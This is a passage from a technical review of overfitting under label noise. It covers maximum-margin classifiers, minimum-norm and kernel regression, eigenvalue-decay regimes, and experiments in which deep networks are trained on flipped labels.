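|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 8.3% | 0.4% | below 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 0.9% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 18.1% | 4.0% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 28.2% | 14.5% |

The slope near p = 0 is about 0.39 for the weakest signal, 0.03 for the middle one and nearly zero for the strongest. In every column, the clean error curves upward as p increases. With ‖μ‖² = 100, doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the clean error by more than four. Label flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2p. This has little effect while the signal is much stronger than the random error, but a large effect once the two are comparable.

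### Sharper criteria since 2021

At ‖μ‖² = 100, ‖μ‖⁴/d is only 0.1, so Chatterji and Long's bound gives almost no information about a classifier whose clean error is below 1 per cent. The bound is weak because the proof limits the growth of ‖w‖ by adding up the lengths of the n training inputs. These inputs are nearly orthogonal, so their sum is only about √n times as long as one of them. Accounting for this replaces ‖μ‖⁴/d with n‖μ‖⁴/d.

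Later papers recovered the missing factor. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) gave a tight bound for correctly labelled data. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) covered flipped labels, but only when p is below a constant, the variance is equal in all directions and the signal is weak.

The most complete criterion comes from Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*. When the scatter is similar in all directions, their upper bound on noisy error is p plus a constant times

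[pn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)] / (1 − 2p)².

These are the three terms of the approximate formula above, up to constants. For normally distributed scatter they also prove a matching lower bound, with the same terms inside a tail probability. If p is fixed and d is well above n², overfitting is benign when ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), and not otherwise. The result holds for any fixed p below 1/2, so in the limit the clean error is zero for every such p, as it is for the singular-weight rules.

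When the first term, pn/d, dominates, the clean error grows faster than in proportion to p, although the term itself resembles the linear growth that Kornowski and colleagues describe. The term dominates when the signal is strong, because strengthening the signal doesn't reduce it. It measures the squared size of the random scatter in w·x, while the clean error is the probability that this scatter exceeds the signal. If the scatter is normal, that probability is roughly exp(−d/(8pn)) when p is small, which grows much faster than p. Hashimoto and colleagues also allow inputs with heavy tails. If the probability of a scatter larger than z falls like z^(−a), the clean error in this regime is of order (pn/d)^(a/2). The model requires finite variance and hence a > 2, so the clean error again grows faster than in proportion to p.

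Chatterji and Long left out the bias term, a constant that most linear classifiers add to w·x. Kondo's *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proved that overfitting can remain benign with this term. The dimension requirement is the same if the scatter is equal in all directions, but may be stricter otherwise.

The norm used to measure the weights matters more. If a classifier minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their Euclidean norm, its error still tends to zero even when a constant share of the labels is wrong, but only at a logarithmic rate. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers* (2022) proves this and calls it a negative result, since classifiers that don't interpolate converge much faster on the same problem.

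### When the dimension is only a multiple of the sample size

All these benign results require d/n to grow without limit. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) studied the case where d/n is a constant above 1, which they call mild overparameterisation. Their inputs form two normal clusters with standard deviation 1 in each direction, and ‖μ‖ is at least a constant times √(log n). With correct labels, the maximum-margin classifier's clean error falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n. When labels are flipped with a fixed probability, the clean error stays above a positive constant however large n is. With early stopping, it converges to zero despite the flipped labels.

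The proof of the lower bound uses the training inputs from class +1 that are labeled −1. There are about pn/2 of them, and each equals μ plus random scatter. Their average is μ plus a remainder of length about √(d/(pn/2)), which is √(2r/p). An interpolating classifier puts all of these inputs on the −1 side, so their average must lie there too. If μ lies on the correct side, its distance from the boundary is therefore at most √(2r/p), even if the clusters are very far apart. The clean error is then at least Φ(−√(2r/p)).

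When d/n tends to infinity, this limit on the distance disappears. When d/n is fixed, overfitting is tempered, but the lower bound on clean error isn't proportional to p. At r = 2, this bound is 0.08 per cent for p = 0.4 and about 200 times smaller for p = 0.2. The clean error may be much larger than the bound, so the theorem doesn't determine how clean error varies with p. Wen and colleagues leave open exactly how fast d must grow relative to n for overfitting to become benign.

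They began by observing that a ResNet, a neural network commonly used to classify images, kept its performance on CIFAR-10 while it fitted the training data, but that a larger one trained on ImageNet got worse late in training. ImageNet has about a million images and is known to contain labelling errors, and the network had about ten million parameters.

To test whether label noise could cause the difference, Wen and colleagues flipped between 10 and 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a ResNet18 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Validation accuracy first rose and then fell sharply, and the fall was steeper at higher noise levels. They then fixed the noise at 20 per cent and made a related network up to four times wider. The best accuracy during training barely changed, but the final accuracy improved with width, especially among the narrower networks.

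Both results go in the direction the linear theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about its mechanism because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, a neural network's parameter count doesn't play the same role as a linear classifier's input dimension.

### Why classification can succeed where regression fails

In high enough dimension, the maximum-margin classifier also solves a regression problem. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, 2020) proved that with enough features, every training example becomes a support vector. Every score yᵢ(w·xᵢ) then equals 1, so w is the smallest vector whose outputs w·xᵢ exactly equal the labels, +1 or −1. For n examples with d independent normal features of equal variance, d > 10n ln n + n − 1 is enough, which is about 4,700 features for 100 examples. Training with the squared loss or the logistic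 loss then gives the same classifier.

Although the loss used in training no longer matters, the measure used in testing still does. Muthukumar and colleagues analysed normal features in which a single feature determines the outcome. Two numbers describe any linear predictor on such data. The survival S is the share of the true feature's coefficient that the predictor recovers, and the contamination N is the standard deviation of everything the other features add to a prediction. With the target scaled to variance 1, they show that

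excess squared error = (1 − S)² + N²

clean classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(S/N).

Squared error is small only if S is close to 1 and N is close to 0, but classification error is small whenever S is much larger than N, because shrinking a prediction doesn't change its sign. If S = 0.1 and N = 0.01, the squared error is 0.81, little better than the 1.0 from always predicting zero, but the classification error is 3.2 per cent.

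They found data for which this gap persists as n grows. Let d = n^a with a > 1, and let n^b important features, including the true one, share a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. Regression succeeds if q < 1 − b, while classification succeeds if q < 1 − b + (a − 1)/2. For a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, regression fails above q = 0.5, while classification fails only above q = 0.75. They confirmed this pattern in simulations with 529 examples and 12,167 features.

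Label noise below p = 1/2 doesn't change the thresholds for classification. Between the two thresholds, label flips multiply the survival by about 1 − 2p and leave the contamination almost unchanged. A small clean error of c₀ without noise therefore rises to about c₀/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.1, for example, an error of 3.2 per cent becomes about 4 per cent. The slope near p = 0 is 2c₀, which tends to zero as c₀ does. In regression, noise in the targets adds directly to the squared error through the contamination term N².

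Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, use the same two quantities to study learners that combine two sets of features. Under regularity conditions, minimum-norm classification is benign exactly when contamination becomes negligible relative to survival. Adding features can change both quantities, so two benign sets can be harmful when combined, and two harmful sets can become benign. In one of their constructions, combining the sets makes regression harmful but leaves classification benign.

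## Minimum-norm linear and kernel regression: error proportional to noise variance

In classification, clean error can rise linearly with label noise, rise nonlinearly, or not rise at all. In minimum-norm regression, the expected excess squared error is always linear in the noise variance σ². At any sample size, it equals a fixed amount plus a constant times σ². This follows from the algebra of the method, so linearity is weak evidence of how well the learner handles noise. The slope is more informative, and it can be close to zero or arbitrarily large.

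### Why the line is always straight

Like the kernel machines in the 2018 experiments, any minimum-norm linear or kernel regression predicts a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights w₁(x), …, wₙ(x) that depend only on the inputs. Suppose each target is the correct value plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The prediction then splits into what the learner would have predicted from noiseless targets and a weighted sum of the noise terms. The noise averages to zero, so the two parts do not interact in the expected squared error, and

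excess squared error = B + Fσ².

B is the error the learner would make with noiseless targets. The slope F is the average of w₁² + … + wₙ² over training sets and new inputs.

In these terms, the slopes from earlier sections are F = 1 for the nearest-neighbour rule, 1/k for an average of k neighbours and 2/3 for linear interpolation in one dimension. The error of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the norm and doesn't interpolate, also grows linearly with noise variance. The noise can have any distribution with a finite variance, but errors in different targets must be uncorrelated. If a faulty instrument shifted a batch of targets in the same direction, their errors would add up instead of cancelling, and F would no longer measure the error that noise adds.

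### Features of equal variance

The slope is easy to calculate for linear regression on d independent normal features with variance 1. Let γ = d/n be the number of features per training example, with γ above 1 so that an exact fit is possible. If the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, the minimum-norm coefficients are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The noise vector ξ adds Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ to them, and the resulting squared error is ξᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ. Its average over the noise is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. For normal features the expected value of that inverse is the identity matrix divided by d − n − 1, so

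F = n/(d − n − 1), which tends to 1/(γ − 1).

At γ = 2 the slope is 1, as for the nearest-neighbour rule. At γ = 11 it is 0.1, as if the learner averaged ten targets. With 100 examples, these cases correspond to 200 and 1,100 features. With only 102 features the slope is 100, because there is almost no freedom in choosing the coefficients, and fitting every noisy target requires very large ones.

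Extra features help because, in high dimension, a new input is nearly orthogonal to every training input. Each training target then gets a weight of about 1/√d in size, and the squares of the n weights add up to about n/d.

The same near-orthogonality makes the signal harder to recover. The fit recovers only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the span of the n training inputs, which on average accounts for n/d of the vector's squared length. If that squared length is 1, then B = 1 − 1/γ, which is 0.5 at γ = 2 and 0.91 at γ = 11. At γ = 11, noise barely affects the learner, but it has also learned very little. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) finds that optimally tuned ridge regression has strictly lower risk than this fit at every γ in the large-sample limit.

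A better interpolating fit could avoid losing the signal, but it could not avoid the error caused by the noise. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) derived the lowest error that any linear interpolator can have. The difference between an interpolator's coefficients and the true ones must reproduce the noise exactly on the training inputs. The difference that adds the least test error is the smallest one that does so, measured after the features have been rescaled and rotated to be uncorrelated with variance 1. For normal features, correlated or not, the expected error it adds is again σ²n/(d − n − 1).

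So at γ = 2, even an interpolator built using the true coefficients would have an expected excess of at least σ². For the excess to vanish, d must grow faster than n. With 10,000 examples and a million features, the minimum is about 0.01σ². Muthukumar and colleagues also show that interpolators designed to use few features handle noise badly, because they concentrate it in a few coefficients instead of spreading it across many.

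### Features of unequal variance

A fit can keep the signal and still spread the noise if a few features have large variance and very many have small variance. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this succeeds. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

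r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance, and are smaller otherwise. Let k* be the first k at which r_k reaches a constant multiple of n. If k* is less than a certain fraction of n, the noise contributes

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the error, up to constant factors above and below. If k* is larger than that, the excess is at least a constant times σ².

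The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the error from using the minor directions to fit the remaining noise. With equal variances and d much larger than n, k* is zero and the second term is n/d, which agrees with the exact calculation.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten features with variance 1 and 100,000 features with variance 0.001. If r₁₀ = 100,000 is large enough to meet the threshold, then k* = 10. The two terms are 10/1,000 and 1,000/100,000, so the slope is about 0.02, up to the constants.

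Bartlett and colleagues require three ratios to tend to zero for the whole excess to vanish: k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n. The third condition keeps the total variance small compared with n, so that the minor features don't obscure the signal. These conditions are hard to meet with a fixed, infinite list of features. If λᵢ falls like i^(−α) (ln i)^(−β), they hold only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the variances is barely finite.

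These conditions are much easier to meet when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n. The main variances can then fall exponentially fast, provided that the same small variance is added in every direction. The total added variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) makes a similar split into a signal block and a high-dimensional block that absorbs noise, and seeks conditions under which the excess error vanishes when the learner minimises an arbitrary norm.

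### Kernel regression as linear regression

Kernel regression is linear regression on features that the kernel defines. Any kernel of the usual kind can be written as

K(x, z) = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(z) + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(z) + …,

where the eigenfunctions φᵢ are uncorrelated under the input distribution and have mean square 1. The eigenvalues λᵢ play the role of the feature variances. On a circle with evenly distributed inputs, the eigenfunctions of a kernel that depends only on distance are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises. Including a component of size v in the fit adds v²/λᵢ to the squared norm, so the minimum-norm fit uses high frequencies only when the targets force it to.

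Mallinar and colleagues start from a formula for the test error that several groups had derived with methods from statistical physics. Without a ridge penalty, it assigns each eigenfunction a learnability

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

which is the share of that component the fit recovers. The constant κ is chosen so that the learnabilities add up to n. If the true function has coefficients vᵢ, the excess squared error is approximately

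E₀ × [sum of (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²] − σ², with E₀ = n/(n − sum of Lᵢ²).

The slope is therefore E₀ − 1. The learnabilities sum to n. If n eigenfunctions have Lᵢ = 1 and the rest have Lᵢ = 0, the sum of squares is also n and the error is infinite. If the total is spread thinly over many more eigenfunctions, the sum of squares is small and noise adds little to the error.

If all d features have equal variance, each Lᵢ is 1/γ and the formula gives a slope of 1/(γ − 1). In the example with ten major and 100,000 minor features, the formula gives a slope of 0.018, and a signal carried by the major features loses less than 1 per cent.

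### Three kinds of eigenvalue decay

As n grows with a fixed kernel, κ tends to zero and the fit converges to the true function, so only the noise term remains. Its limit depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Mallinar and colleagues' theorem covers three cases.

| Eigenvalues, no ridge penalty | Limiting slope | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| i^(−1)(log i)^(−α), α > 1 | 0 | benign |
| i^(−α), α > 1 | α − 1 | tempered |
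| i^(−log i) or faster | infinite | catastrophic |

A fixed positive ridge penalty also brings the slope to zero for any of these kernels, but the learner then no longer interpolates.

The middle case follows from S(κ), the sum of the learnabilities. Differentiating each Lᵢ shows that the sum of Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) equals −κS′(κ). For power-law eigenvalues, S is proportional to κ^(−1/α) when κ is small, so −κS′(κ) = S/α = n/α. The sum of Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) is also n minus the sum of the Lᵢ², which is the denominator of E₀, so E₀ = n/(n/α) = α. The total error against noisy targets therefore tends to ασ², and the excess to (α − 1)σ².

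The same calculation shows how fast the error diverges in the catastrophic case. If each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction of the one before, −κS′(κ) tends to a constant and the error grows in proportion to n. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound of this order for independent features. They also proved that the error stays between two positive constants when the eigenvalues follow a power law, but they did not obtain the exact value α − 1.

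### Laplace kernels, wide networks and Gaussian kernels

For inputs on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall like i^(−(d+1)/d), so α = 1 + 1/d and the predicted excess is σ²/d. An infinitely wide neural network, trained in a standard way, behaves like a kernel machine with the neural tangent kernel. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the eigenvalues of this kernel decay at the same rate when the inputs lie on a sphere, so the predicted excess is again σ²/d. The table compares this prediction with the slope of simplicial interpolation from the earlier section.

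| Dimension d | Predicted slope, Laplace or ReLU kernel | Simplicial interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, roughly like exp(−i^(2/d)) according to Mallinar and colleagues, so the formula predicts catastrophic overfitting, in which the error eventually grows like n^(2/d). A thousandfold increase in the sample size multiplies the error by 1,000 when the dimension d is 2, but only by about 4 when d is 10.

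A catastrophic kernel may therefore look harmless in high dimension at any realistic sample size. Mallinar and colleagues saw no divergence on a 1,000-dimensional sphere with up to a million examples. They say this is why the Gaussian kernel doesn't look catastrophic on MNIST, whose training set is much smaller.

Their main check used inputs spread evenly over a sphere and targets made of pure noise with variance 1, so the correct function was zero everywhere. As n grew, the median error over 100 runs fell towards zero for a Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.1, levelled off for a Laplace kernel without a ridge, and diverged for a Gaussian kernel without one. In higher dimensions the divergence began at larger sample sizes.

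A second experiment tested the value α. The researchers drew 10,000 independent normal features, scaled them to have exact power-law variances, and fitted up to 1,024 examples. The error approached ασ² for each α they tried. This confirms the algebra, but the data satisfied the formula's main assumption by construction. A third experiment, with the real Laplace kernel on spheres of different dimensions d, is a stronger test. The excess fell roughly as 1/d, though Mallinar and colleagues note that they couldn't distinguish 1/d from c/d for some constant c below 1.

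### A case where the exact answer is known

In one dimension, as the sample grows, the gaps between inputs become tiny compared with the bandwidth, and the Laplace kernel's fit approaches linear interpolation, a limit that Mallinar and colleagues mention. The excess error is therefore 2σ²/3. The formula predicts σ², which is 50 per cent too high.

An exact calculation by a different route confirms the lower value. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, place n training inputs at equal distances around a circle. On such a grid, waves with frequencies k, k + n, k − n, k + 2n and so on take identical values at every training input. The data can't distinguish them, so the fit divides each observed component among the whole group in proportion to the eigenvalues. The slope is the average, over the n groups, of

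(sum of squared eigenvalues in the group) / (sum of eigenvalues in the group)².

For a Laplace kernel with fixed bandwidth and large n, the group that contains the frequency tn, with t between 0 and 1, has eigenvalues proportional to 1/(m + t)², one for each integer m. The ratio is then 1 − (2/3)sin²(πt), which averages 2/3 over t. The constant c that Mallinar and colleagues couldn't determine is therefore 2/3 on the circle.

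The grid formula also implies that the slope on a grid is at most 1 for every kernel, because the squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. For the Gaussian kernel the slope tends to 1, although the eigenvalue formula predicts infinity and the experiments with random inputs did diverge. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases. The difference is that a random sample always has some inputs unusually close together, while a grid has none. A very smooth function that must fit two conflicting targets at almost the same place swings widely over a large region around them.

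### The assumption about eigenfunctions

The formula treats the values of the eigenfunctions at each input as independent normal variables. Mallinar and colleagues write that this step "discards most of the information in the problem", but justify it by the close match with experiments. They list the need to check it for each kernel as a limitation.

The assumption that the features are independent and normal is false on a circle, where the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines of one angle and the values of the first two determine all the others. The assumption also means that a new input has no neighbours, because it resembles no training input more than another. On a real line, every new input inside the sample's range lies between two training inputs whose low-frequency features are almost the same as its own. Regression with the Laplace kernel uses only those two targets, with positive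 weights that add up to nearly 1, so the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. In the random model, the weights are spread over many targets, with both signs, and their squares add up to 1 on average.

It is less clear how much this matters in higher dimensions. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) studied Laplace kernels on a noiseless two-class problem. The physics-based prediction held when the ridge penalty was above a threshold and failed below it. Without a ridge, it gave the right rate of learning only in the limit of infinite dimension. This result concerns the rate of learning rather than the effect of noise on error, but it suggests that the formula should do worst in one dimension. The same paper reports that the prediction works very well on standard image data.

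Cheng and colleagues argue that dependence between features can change the regime as well as the constant. Their proof that power-law kernels are tempered requires the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n kernel matrix to stay above a certain level, which independent features guarantee. When they used sines or cosines as features, the eigenvalue fell far below that level. On a two-dimensional disk, the Laplace kernel's test error stayed bounded as n grew, while that of a ReLU neural tangent kernel kept rising. They conclude that the prediction of tempered overfitting for all power-law kernels "might be too optimistic".

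Neither finding overturns the prediction for the two kernels. With normally distributed inputs on a line, the Laplace kernel's smallest matrix eigenvalue also vanished, yet its error stayed bounded, so tempered overfitting can occur without the eigenvalue level that the proof requires. On the disk, Cheng and colleagues use an expression that equals the neural tangent kernel only for inputs of length 1, whereas Mallinar and colleagues make their claim for inputs on a sphere. The experiment does support the broader point that eigenvalues alone don't determine the regime.

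### No benign overfitting in fixed dimension

Several theorems show that the excess error can't vanish for common kernels in fixed dimension. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved this for the Laplace kernel in every odd dimension. They assume a smooth, nonzero true function, noise of +1 or −1, and an input density bounded above and away from zero. With probability tending to one, the excess is above a positive constant for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data can't remove the excess.

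The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. A wide kernel produces a smooth fit. At each training input, this fit differs from the true function by exactly 1, the size of the noise. Because the fit is smooth, the error persists over a distance comparable to the spacing of the inputs, about n^(−1/d), and the n regions of this width fill a fixed share of the space. A very narrow kernel produces a fit with thin spikes at the training inputs and values near zero between them. Noise then adds little error, but the fit misses the true function between the inputs. Narrowing the kernel therefore lowers the slope F of the straight line and raises the noiseless error B. Rakhlin and Zhai show that the two ranges of bandwidth overlap, so no bandwidth avoids both problems.

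Beaglehole and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels, for inputs on a regular grid in any fixed dimension. For a cosine target with 20 inputs and σ² = 1, their exact error formula gives the lowest total error when the kernel is about as wide as the gap between inputs, and even that minimum is far from zero.

In both papers, the lower bound shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises. This is consistent with a slope of 1/d, because a lower bound can be well below the true value.

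*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* gives the most general of these results, which does not assume a kernel method. The result applies to any function that fits the data and whose norm is within a constant factor A of the smallest possible. The norm measures the size of the function and its derivatives up to order k. When the norm uses squared derivatives, which is the case closest to kernels, the theorem requires k to lie between d/2 and 3d/4. For large n, the excess then stays above a positive constant times A^(−2d/(2k−d)).

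The Laplace kernel corresponds to k = (d + 1)/2, which is in this range only when d ≥ 3. For this kernel the factor is A^(−2d), so in three dimensions, allowing twice the minimum norm makes the bound 64 times weaker. The proof first bounds the minimum norm from above by building an interpolating function out of separate bumps. It then shows that many noisy training inputs are far from all others, and that a function within the norm limit must stay wrong in a neighbourhood of each.

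The theorem also covers norms based on other powers of the derivatives. For those, the fit is not a weighted sum of the targets with fixed weights, so the argument that error grows linearly with σ² doesn't apply. The error is still proportional to σ² when the correct function is zero, because doubling all the targets doubles the minimum-norm fit, but it need not be when the correct function is nonzero.

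One way around these results is to change the shape of the kernel as n grows. Beaglehole and colleagues added a much narrower copy of the Laplace kernel to the original one. The combined kernel still fits every target, using thin spikes on top of a smooth curve that resembles ridge regression. In the extreme case, described by Mallinar and colleagues, a constant is added to the kernel only when its two inputs are identical. Away from the training inputs, this kernel's predictions are exactly those of ridge regression, and the slope of its error against noise variance tends to zero. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Haas and colleagues proved in 2023 that kernel interpolation in fixed dimension can be consistent with a suitable choice of bandwidth.

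### From squared error to classification error

A kernel machine trained on the labels +1 and −1 is the same regression followed by taking the sign. Flipping labels with probability p does two things to the targets. It shrinks their average from the correct label to 1 − 2p times that label, and it adds noise with variance 4p(1 − p). If the fit would be perfect with correct labels, its squared error against them becomes

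4p² + 4p(1 − p)F.

This is linear in p only when F = 1, where it equals 4p. At F = 0.1, doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly triples it, from 0.076 to 0.224. So squared error that is linear in the noise variance is generally not linear in the share of wrong labels.

Taking the sign of the prediction further changes how the error depends on p. A prediction is wrong only when the noise term outweighs the signal 1 − 2p. The probability of this depends on the whole distribution of the noise term, while F fixes only its variance. The one-dimensional Laplace kernel has F = 2/3 and a clean error of exactly p in the limit, because its prediction has the same sign as the nearer of two targets. Another learner could have the same F but spread its weights over many labels, as in the model with independent normal features. The noise term is then approximately normal, and the clean error is Φ(−(1 − 2p)/√(4p(1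 − p)F)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Flip probability p | Laplace kernel on a line, F = 2/3 | Spread weights, F = 2/3 | Spread weights, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.6% | below 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 5.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 29.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 40.1% | 25.9% |

The two learners with F = 2/3 have the same squared error at every noise level, but at p = 0.05 one misclassifies about nine times as many inputs as the other. With spread weights, the classification error is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply as p increases. A tempered slope in regression is therefore compatible with a clean classification error that is linear in p, or with one that is negligible until the noise is heavy.

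Kernel classifiers on real images therefore have to be measured separately. Mallinar and colleagues trained Laplace and Gaussian kernels to fit ten-class MNIST exactly and plotted clean test error against the share of wrong labels. They describe the Laplace kernel as more tempered than the Gaussian, which matches its smaller rise in clean error, calculated earlier from the 2018 experiments.

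## Deep networks trained on flipped labels

The evidence on label noise in deep networks is mostly experimental. It begins with *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly chosen labels, which the networks fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, test error rose with the share randomised. In 2020, two researchers at Harvard proposed a rule for how large that rise should be.

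### A conjecture about reproduced noise

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, start with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They relabelled the images as animals or objects, then changed the labels of 30 per cent of the cats from "animal" to "object". Cats are a tenth of the data, so only 3 per cent of the training labels were wrong. They trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, until it made no training errors. It then classified about 30 per cent of new cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although no image was labelled as a cat in training.

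They conjecture that an interpolating classifier reproduces the distribution of the training labels within every group of inputs it can tell apart. More precisely, for a given division of all inputs into groups, let q be the probability that the same kind of network, trained on n examples labelled by group, would assign a new input to the wrong group. The conjecture is that the probability of any event defined by a new input's group and the classifier's prediction changes by at most q if the prediction is replaced with a label drawn the way the training labels were.

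The linear relation follows in one step. Let the groups be the correct classes, so that q is the clean error of a network trained on correct labels, as in the nearest-neighbour calculation. The relevant event is a mismatch between the group and the label. It has probability p for noisy labels and probability c, the clean error, for predictions. So

|c − p| ≤ q.

If q is 0.02, the clean error c at p = 0.1 must lie between 8 and 12 per cent. As n grows and q tends to zero, c tends to p at every noise level, so the plot of c against p approaches a straight line with slope one. The same argument covers any number of classes, with the share of wrong labels w in place of p. It also covers uneven noise, where c tends to the average flip rate.

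Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule under any measure of distance, assuming only that the training input nearest to a random test input has almost the same distribution as a random test input. The conjecture remains unproved for networks, so deriving the linear growth in error from it leaves open why a network should reproduce the label distribution.

The conjecture also rules out benign overfitting on any task the learner can master. If q tends to zero while p stays at 0.1, the clean error cannot tend to zero. Maximum-margin classifiers in very high dimension and weighted votes with singular weights are counterexamples. Nakkiran and Bansal limit the claim to "natural" distributions and acknowledge that they cannot yet specify which distributions or classifiers qualify.

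### Tests and exceptions

In the most direct test, airplanes in CIFAR-10 were mislabelled as automobiles with a probability p that ranged from 0 to 1. The best possible classifier would call no airplane an automobile when p is below 1/2 and every airplane an automobile when p is above it. But for a Wide ResNet with no training errors, the share of new airplanes it called automobiles was close to p over the whole range.

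Another test corrupted all ten classes at once. Each image had a 50 per cent chance of keeping its correct label and 20 and 30 per cent chances of receiving one of two wrong labels assigned to its class. The network's mistakes on new images went to the same wrong classes in similar proportions. Fully grown decision trees did the same when classifying DNA sequences, with flip probabilities up to 50 per cent.

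Heavy noise, however, is a weak test of whether clean error grows linearly. The clean error of a three-neighbour vote grows only like p² near zero, but it still reaches 35 per cent at p = 0.4. Light noise is a better test, and there the results for the kernel machines of 2018 contradict the conjecture. With 15,000 MNIST images and 9 per cent of the labels wrong, the Laplacian machine had q = 2.4 per cent, so under the conjecture its clean error should have been at least 6.6 per cent. The noisy test errors that Belkin, Ma and Mandal published imply 2.7 per cent. Nakkiran and Bansal did find that a Gaussian kernel reproduced noise on MNIST, but they used a random confusion matrix like the one above, which concentrates many wrong labels on few classes and makes them harder to outvote.

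They list other exceptions. A fully connected network did not confine its errors to cats, because it cannot reliably distinguish cats from dogs even when trained on correct labels. A ResNet whose training was stopped early did not fit the noisy cat labels, so it did not reproduce the noise in its predictions.

The conjecture also fails for ensembles. If each separately trained network misclassifies a given image with probability p, independently of the others, a majority vote removes most of the errors, as it does among nearest neighbours. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that ensembles of interpolating networks come much closer to the optimum than their members do. In some experiments, changing only the random initial weights between members helped about as much as giving each member a new training set. The nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, gives identical predictions each time it is trained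 on the same data. A network's mistake on a new image therefore depends partly on chance in training, not only on which similar images had wrong labels.

### Noise profiles from 2022

In a study that Nakkiran later initiated, Mallinar and colleagues tested whether the harm persists as the training set grows. They trained networks at several sample sizes and measured clean test error at each noise level.

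| Task | Network and training | Flip range | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | Wide ResNet, fitted exactly | 0 to 0.5 | Error settles above zero and rises with noise |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Wide ResNet, fitted exactly | 0 to 0.9 | Error settles above zero and rises with noise |
| SVHN house numbers, 0 or 1 | Wide ResNet, fitted exactly | 0 to 0.5 | Profile quickly reaches a roughly straight line |
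| SVHN house numbers, 0 or 1 | Wide ResNet, stopped early | 0 to 0.5 | Error approaches zero even at sizeable noise |
| MNIST, even or odd | Fully connected, 3 × 1,024 units, fitted exactly | Several levels | Error settles above zero |
| MNIST, even or odd | Same network, one pass through the data | Several levels | Error approaches zero |
| Constant label on a sphere | Fully connected, 3 × 1,024 units, fitted exactly | 0 to 0.5 | Error stays above zero even at slight noise |

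Each wrong label was drawn only from the incorrect classes, so a noise level of 0.9 means that 90 per cent of the labels were wrong. With ten classes, labels at that noise level carry no information. VGG-19, a network of a different design, also gave a tempered profile in a single run on the ten-class CINIC-10 images.

The sphere experiment isolates the effect of noise best. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct label was +1 everywhere. A network trained on correct labels sees only +1, so q is essentially zero at every sample size. The researchers flipped a share p of the labels to −1 and trained on up to 360,000 examples, until the mean squared training error fell to 0.0001. Even with the largest training set, the network did not learn to predict +1 everywhere.

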